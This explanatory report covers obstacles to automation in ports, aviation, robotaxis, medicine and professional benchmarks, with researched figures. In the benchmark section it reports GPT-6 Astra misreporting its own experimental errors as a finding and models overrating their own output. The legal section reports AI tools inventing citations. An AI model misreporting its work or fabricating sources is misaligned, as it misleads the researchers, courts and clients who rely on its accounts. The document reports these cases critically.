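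### Port cranes and the dockworkers' contract

Port automation is much more mature. Assembly Magazine describes driverless vehicles that carry containers, cranes that stack them with little human help, and gates that check in trucks automatically. Port machines have an easier job than household robots because containers come in a few standard sizes and the operator controls who enters the yard. Chinese ports lead in using this equipment, according to *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* (Baertlein, 2025).

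On the American East and Gulf Coasts, a labour contract limits its use. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents about 45,000 dockworkers there, went on strike for three days in October 2024. It then agreed a contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved it, according to Fortune (2025), and it raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. USMX's *Master Contract* sets these limits until September 30, 2030:

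- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, meaning equipment that works without any human interaction.
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.
- They may use new remotely operated stacking cranes in the yard, but a union member must control the movement of containers for ships and trucks. When the port is serving both at once, each crane needs at least one operator.
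- Before introducing other new technology, they must negotiate staffing and job protections with the union. If the talks fail, an arbitrator decides.

These limits apply however well the equipment performs. A ship-to-shore crane that never dropped a container would still need a person on board, so the barrier is social, even though it takes the form of a binding contract. The union objects to losing jobs, and a better crane makes that objection stronger. Dockworkers on the West Coast belong to a different union, and their 2023 agreement left automated terminals in place, according to S&P Global. Both coasts can buy the same equipment, so the difference between them comes mainly from bargaining. The East Coast limits expire at the end of September 2030, so employers could win the right to use more automation before the year ends, but they probably couldn't build much of it by then.

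### Why airliners still need two pilots

Autopilots already fly airliners for most of a long journey. Flyer's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes an Airbus demonstration in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself while the pilots kept their hands just above the controls. But European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

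Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments in which a pilot was alone for up to 150 minutes. It concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

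First, someone has to notice if the pilot becomes ill. In one simulation study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less accurate, particularly if the pilot was only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for strange commands does not help much during cruise flight, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through it together. Aircraft systems can check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

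Waking the second pilot does not solve these problems at once, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act sensibly. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues also point out that healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours and that a lone pilot cannot leave the controls.

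The study did not prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is unsafe. Manufacturers withheld details of some systems they planned to use, and one experiment had few participants. But those who want to change the rule must prove that single-pilot flying is safe, and they have not done so. EASA has paused its work on the idea until there is more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). Flying's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* describes the technology as a "smart cockpit" that automates more tasks and monitors the crew.

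The two-pilot rule is a legal barrier with a technical reason. An autopilot can do much of the second pilot's work at the controls, but it can't yet replace the second pilot's watching, checking and help in an emergency. Under EASA's test, unlike the dockworkers' contract, better technology could change the outcome. Airlines may not be in a hurry, though, because letting one pilot sleep during the cruise would save little money if limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, as Rutten and colleagues expect.

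## Driverless cars: what the safety records show

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the controls, which airliners are not allowed to do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than half a million of these rides a week in American cities. Driverless cars therefore have a long record of ordinary use, which is the best kind of evidence, although most of the data come from the company that runs the cars.

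### From sensor to steering

A robotaxi repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors scan the surroundings. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).
2. Perception software combines the signals, finds the car's position on a detailed stored map, and labels nearby objects as cars, cyclists, traffic cones and so on.
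3. Prediction software estimates where each moving object may go in the next few seconds.
4. Planning software picks a path and a speed, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic rules and progress towards the destination.
5. Control software converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

The car does all this without a human driver, but only under set conditions, such as which streets it may use, how fast it may go and in what weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway rides in five of them. Waymo can shrink this operating area with a software update. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, can also remove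 roads from it.

When the software cannot resolve a question, such as whether a lane is blocked, the car sends the question and its camera views to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a route. The software still steers the car. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that "It is not autonomous driving", because so many people work behind the scenes. Waymo replies that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The crash record measures the cars and the staff together, so it cannot show how the software would perform alone.

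### How to compare crash rates

Crash counts can be alarming but a poor measure of safety. *California to Waymo* (Land Line, 2026) reports that California had recorded 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 by November 19, and that Waymo's cars were in 536 of them. But Waymo also does most of the driverless driving in the state, and many of these crashes are trivial. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. A fair comparison requires rates per mile driven for crashes of similar severity.

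US government researchers estimate that human drivers don't report about 32% of crashes with injuries to the police, while robotaxi companies must report every one they know of. To allow for this, researchers can raise the human crash figure or leave out robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

A fair comparison also needs similar roads. A car driven in central San Francisco meets more cyclists and junctions than one in a quiet suburb, so a national average is a poor benchmark for it.

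A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human figure used for comparison should also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number would make a robotaxi fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is compared with human drivers.

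### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of 58. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

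| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a journal article by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered the first 56.7 million miles. They used the crash reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

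Waymo's rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human rate varies more than threefold. So the percentages depend heavily on how Waymo estimates the human rate. Waymo raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which are often the busiest.

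Critics also object that comparing new cars full of sensors with all other cars, including old ones, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, suggests otherwise. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

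A better objection is that many of the cars are empty and so have fewer people to injure, but this can't explain most of the difference. Nearly half of the 121 million miles that Waymo drove in California over 18 months were without a passenger, according to Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. Yet crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% rarer, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

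The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Including them is right for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent today, but a robotaxi that beats this average may still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### An independent check

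The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has done the most useful outside study. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal reports of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. They read the description of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it, instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They included the doubtful cases, which counted against the robotaxis.

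That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, or about 72% lower if the seven crashes with unclear injury reports are all counted as injury crashes.

In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the figure Waymo uses. Most of the gap probably arises because Waymo allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Using Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about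 76% lower than the human rate. Waymo's weighting seems reasonable, since its cars spend their time on those streets, but the exact percentage for a city is less reliable than the finding that the reduction is large.

The check is only partly independent, because the incident reports and the mileage still came from Waymo. It also took three researchers a great deal of reading, and they think the method will become impractical as fleets grow. They recommend that regulators require every company to report its miles by month and location.

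### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison to work yet. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does better, a fleet with no deaths needs

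n = 3 ÷ (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied. That puts the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national rate, so the lack of fatal crashes is very weak evidence of safety. Human driving on ordinary streets in the same cities is a better comparison than the national rate, which includes freeways and country roads. On those streets, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

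Waymo's record now includes fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck the rider, who died. Neither crash seems to have been the robotaxi's fault, but the figure for human drivers also includes drivers who were not at fault.

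After two fatal crashes, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3. If these were the only two by June 2026, Waymo's rate was about 0.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate on similar streets. The upper bound was about 2.3, slightly above the human rate. So the record suggests Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but does not yet prove it. Waymo agrees it has too few miles to judge and does not publish a separate rate for deaths. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is better evidence for now.

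All these calculations treat the 271 million miles as if one driver had driven them, although Waymo keeps changing the software. Reimer makes this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo drove about 50 million of the miles since its previous safety report. If only those counted, the upper bound would again be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, even if none of them involved a death. Waymo answers that splitting the data would make every estimate less certain, and that recent miles already make up a large share of the total.

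### School buses, a power cut and floods

Waymo's cars have also failed in ways that rarely injure anyone and so hardly affect the crash rates. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia failed to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect: a car that had stopped for a bus, or was about to, could drive on while children might still be crossing.

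Waymo updated the software on November 17 and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin then reported five more illegal passes of school buses that month (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district had documented 19 by November 24, and that day an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles; a robotaxi recall usually means a software update. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, the latest two days earlier (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

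A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation. When lights failed across much of the city, the requests piled up and cars stood still in the road. A remote assistant can easily help one car, but in an emergency hundreds may need help at once. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has since warned that stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines.

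The next problem was flooding. A Waymo that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By April 20, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary measure, and in May it was still working on a permanent remedy. That month it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

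### Freeway work zones and the California ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In the Phoenix area, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

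Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, which is a failure of perception. They also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, a failure of planning that better sensors would do little to fix.

Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

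On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite corrections Waymo had made since May. The ban does not affect ordinary streets. It will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

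Within days, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of November.

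### Good averages and repeated failures

The 82% reduction and the ban are compatible, partly because they cover different roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company says it has driven too few miles on them. Crash rates also exclude incidents in which a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

Even a comparison that included freeways could hide the problem. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 67 injury crashes, Waymo's present rate, where human drivers would have 377. Suppose also that it passes a construction closure once every 10,000 miles, wrongly enters 1% of them, and injures somebody in one entry out of 50. These last three figures are invented, but they show the scale:

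- Closures passed: 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000
- Wrong entries: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Extra injury crashes: 100 ÷ 50 = 2

If the fleet had driven into a work zone 100 times and the total had risen from 67 to 69, the headline reduction would still be 82%.

Such failures repeat because the cars run the same software. Human drivers differ more from one another, but if one Waymo misreads a line of cones, others are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as seven did on May 18.

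A regulator has good reasons to act on this. Road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and they did not choose to take part in a trial. The fleet's lower injury rate elsewhere does not protect them. The failure also recurred after a recall, which is evidence that Waymo could not yet tell whether its fix worked. A ban limited to freeways keeps the safety benefit on city streets, where the evidence for it is strong. Some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver instead, but no published figures show whether that is more dangerous.

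Waymo says that the work-zone incidents on Route 101 were "largely isolated incidents" that caused no collisions or injuries, and that it is cooperating with the DMV to return to the freeways. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argued in July that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by one viral video, as Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right about single videos, but the work-zone incidents form a pattern, since Waymo's cars entered work zones at least 13 times in the spring and three more times in November.

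The freeway ban is a legal barrier with a technical cause, like the two-pilot rule for airliners. The DMV has said what would end the ban, and better software could end it without a change in the law. The ban may also create an economic barrier while it lasts. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that trips without freeways can take different routes, last longer and cost more compared with Uber or Lyft.

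### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's record is very weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Tesla and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, run small driverless services in the United States, and both claim to be safer than human drivers. Outsiders can't check this, because Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found 53 Zoox crashes in the federal reports, ten of them possibly serious enough for a call to the police, but without mileage figures they could not calculate a crash rate. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The car had hardly any safety record by then, so the investigation can't be a judgment on that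 record.

Safety records can differ considerably between companies. About 35% of the reported crashes involving Cruise, a former Waymo competitor owned by General Motors, may have been serious enough for a call to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

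Several Chinese companies, including Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide, also run robotaxis, and some are expanding abroad. *Automated Ride Hailing* (2025), a presentation from an American national laboratory, counted only three companies in commercial service outside the United States. To compare a fleet in Wuhan or Singapore with Waymo's, researchers would need its driverless miles and its injury crashes. They would also need the crash rate of local drivers on the same streets, because a fleet with a lower crash rate than Waymo's might only be driving on easier streets.

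## Professional work: graded tasks and clinical trials

Researchers usually evaluate professional work, as they do translation, by asking other professionals whether it is acceptable. Failures are harder to count than road crashes because they can take years to appear. A badly drafted contract, for example, may cause no trouble until there is a dispute. Researchers have tested AI this way since the 1970s, when a medical program scored higher than the specialists, though no hospital ever used it.

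### MYCIN and the specialists

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. A team at Stanford University built it to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. It had about 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule in *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976), an unidentified bacterium that stains Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in air probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

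Each rule has a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), which for this rule is 0.8. A consultation went roughly like this:

1. MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looked for rules whose conclusions would settle it.
2. It then looked for rules that would settle the conditions of those rules, and so on backwards. Where no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor.
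3. It multiplied the rule's certainty factor by that of its least certain condition. If the doctor was only 0.7 sure that the bacterium was rod-shaped, the conclusion got 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
4. If another rule supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined the two factors a and b as a + b(1 − a). Adding a factor of 0.5 to the 0.56 gives 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78.
5. It chose drugs to cover the likely organisms and left out any that were unsafe for the patient.

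Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. They gave the same written case summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, two less senior doctors and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

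The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study shows that it chose antibiotics about as well as the specialists. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Everyone worked from a written summary, so someone else had already examined the patient and decided which facts mattered.

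*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by MYCIN's builders, gives mostly practical reasons why doctors never used the system. Doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the team's medical experts were leaving, money to extend the rules was hard to find, and the builders wanted to work on a better design. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that the builders had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did.

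Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist quoted in *real doctoring more about perception* (2017), argues instead that hospitals don't use MYCIN because it automated a step that takes doctors hardly any time. An experienced doctor chooses an antibiotic in seconds, after spending much longer examining the patient and reading test results. Computers can now read medical records easily, he argues, but hospitals still don't use MYCIN or almost any of its successors.

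He may be right about the time, but MYCIN was meant to improve the choice of drugs. In eight of the ten meningitis cases, the treating doctors had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Simple if-then rules also spread through hospitals later, inside record systems that already held the patient's data. The builders' next program, ONCOCIN, is better evidence for their account. It helped plan chemotherapy, took five to seven minutes to use, and replaced a form that doctors had been filling in by hand. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in 1981, under the same laws that had applied to MYCIN.

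Some observers had also asked who would be responsible if MYCIN gave bad advice. That question might have become a legal barrier, but nobody got far enough to find out. The barrier was mainly economic, because getting the advice took a busy doctor more time than it seemed to be worth.

### How researchers grade whole pieces of work

MYCIN made one kind of decision, but today's language models can attempt a whole assignment, such as a legal memo, a financial model or an advertisement. Newer tests grade the finished product.

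OpenAI released the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks that typically took about seven hours, and other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time matched or beat the expert in 48% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 reached about 85% in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to the benchmark, but the gain alone doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

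The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to the United Nations University. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test came out in 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

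SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released a harder test, GDPx, in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 12%, at an average cost of $51.41 per task, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place.

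Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against a list of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. The best models met 65% of these requirements in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November test of six models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

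| Test | What counts as success | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional rates the work as equal to or better than an expert's | About 85% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| GDPx | The work passes on a single attempt | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, early November 2026) |
| Epoch's staff work | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No task passed (November 2026) |

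### Why the scores differ so much

The same model, GPT-5.5, scored about 85% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the differences in scores come from the tasks and not from newer models. A GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, as Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* points out, whereas an employee usually has to find out what matters and where it is. GDPx also requires the model to find this information. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and many require video, audio or three-dimensional design rather than text. Of the first systems' failed attempts at these projects, about 46% were below professional quality and about 36% were incomplete or in an unusable form.

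Scores also depend on the grading rules. A model can beat a human expert on GDPval with work that contains a serious mistake, if the expert's work is worse. Epoch's standard allows no missed requirements, so a model that meets 90% of them on average can still fail most tasks.

The requirements also differ in importance. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. On an unfamiliar topic, noticing such a mistake could take a human nearly as long as doing the experiment. In November the models still tended to reuse existing ideas and rate their own output above better human work, so asking a model to check itself is a poor substitute for a reviewer.

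The choice of tasks lowers scores in some tests. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that work. A test that excludes tasks AI can already do will always understate how much of the work AI can do. Such a test is still useful for deciding what to hand over next, but "no task passed" does not mean that AI can do none of Epoch's work. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

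Some GDPx failures came from safety filters rather than technical limits. The filters stopped models from completing certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the study of how to make AI act as people intend. When SemiAnalysis left out those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first. A developer could raise its model's score by loosening the filters, without making the model more capable.

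Finally, the professionals who graded a core set of GDPval tasks agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a model's score depends partly on who grades it, as MYCIN's did.

The clearest measure of reliability is AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would require about 91% accuracy per attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. An analyst who got one answer in eleven wrong would need a colleague to check the work.

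### Doctors, chatbots and the two together

Medical studies have compared doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone, and the results can differ a great deal. Two studies measured all three on written cases:

| Study | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), GPT-4: median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), a Google model: correct diagnosis among the first ten suggestions | 36% | 52% | 59% |

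The first study randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Access to the model made almost no difference to their scores, though the model alone did much better than either group. The doctors apparently asked it the wrong questions or did not change their minds in response to its answers. In a later trial in Pakistan, doctors who could use GPT-4o after 20 hours of training scored about 71%, compared with 43% for doctors without access to the model. Training may explain some of the larger benefit, but the model was also newer and the Pakistani doctors started from a lower score.

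Both studies in the table gave the model a case that a person had already written up, as Yu and colleagues did for MYCIN. Questioning the patient is harder. Google tested AMIE, a language model that interviews patients by text, on 159 scenarios played by actors. Specialists rated it above 20 primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnosis and empathy. Doctors rarely interview patients by text, so the format favoured AMIE.

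AMIE has since interviewed 100 real patients before they saw a primary-care doctor, in a study at a Boston hospital reported in 2026. A physician monitored the chats and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and reviewers who did not know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors'. The reviewers found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value for money. The doctors could see AMIE's summary beforehand, so the study has no true comparison group of doctors working alone.

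Patients who consult a chatbot on their own may get much less from it. In a randomized trial published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, but a more accurate model would not help much if users still described the problem badly.

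The largest test in routine care took place at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI built a tool that checks what a clinician enters in the patient's record and interrupts only when it detects a possible mistake. MYCIN failed because clinicians had to log on to a separate system and type information twice, and this tool requires neither. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

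Patients of the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt better afterwards. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. But the reviewers judged records, which can improve without patients' health improving. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. The benefit appeared after Penda's managers had encouraged clinicians to act on the warnings, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less.

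In a Chinese randomized trial published in 2026, some of the 2,069 patients waiting to see hospital specialists first talked to a chatbot that took their history and prepared a referral report. Their consultations were 29% shorter, and patients and doctors both rated the care more highly. None of these studies has shown that a language model makes patients recover faster or live longer. There is good evidence that AI can help with diagnosis and paperwork under a clinician's supervision, but much less that it can safely treat patients by itself.

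### Legal research and invented citations

AI also does better on short legal questions than on long assignments. In 2024 Stanford researchers found that research tools sold by the two main legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. A year later Vals AI, a testing company, gave 200 research questions to four AI products and a group of lawyers working without AI. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

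But every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks in early November. The 206 tasks cover 11 fields, or about 19 each, so a model could score zero in law with a true success rate of up to about 15%, which would still be far from good enough. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, also gives a model several documents to search, and scores a piece of work at zero if it contains a serious factual error such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK, but again we can infer little from this about how often either fails.

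Courts have already seen many of these errors. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, and it passed 1,000 entries in early 2026. People without a lawyer wrote many of the filings.

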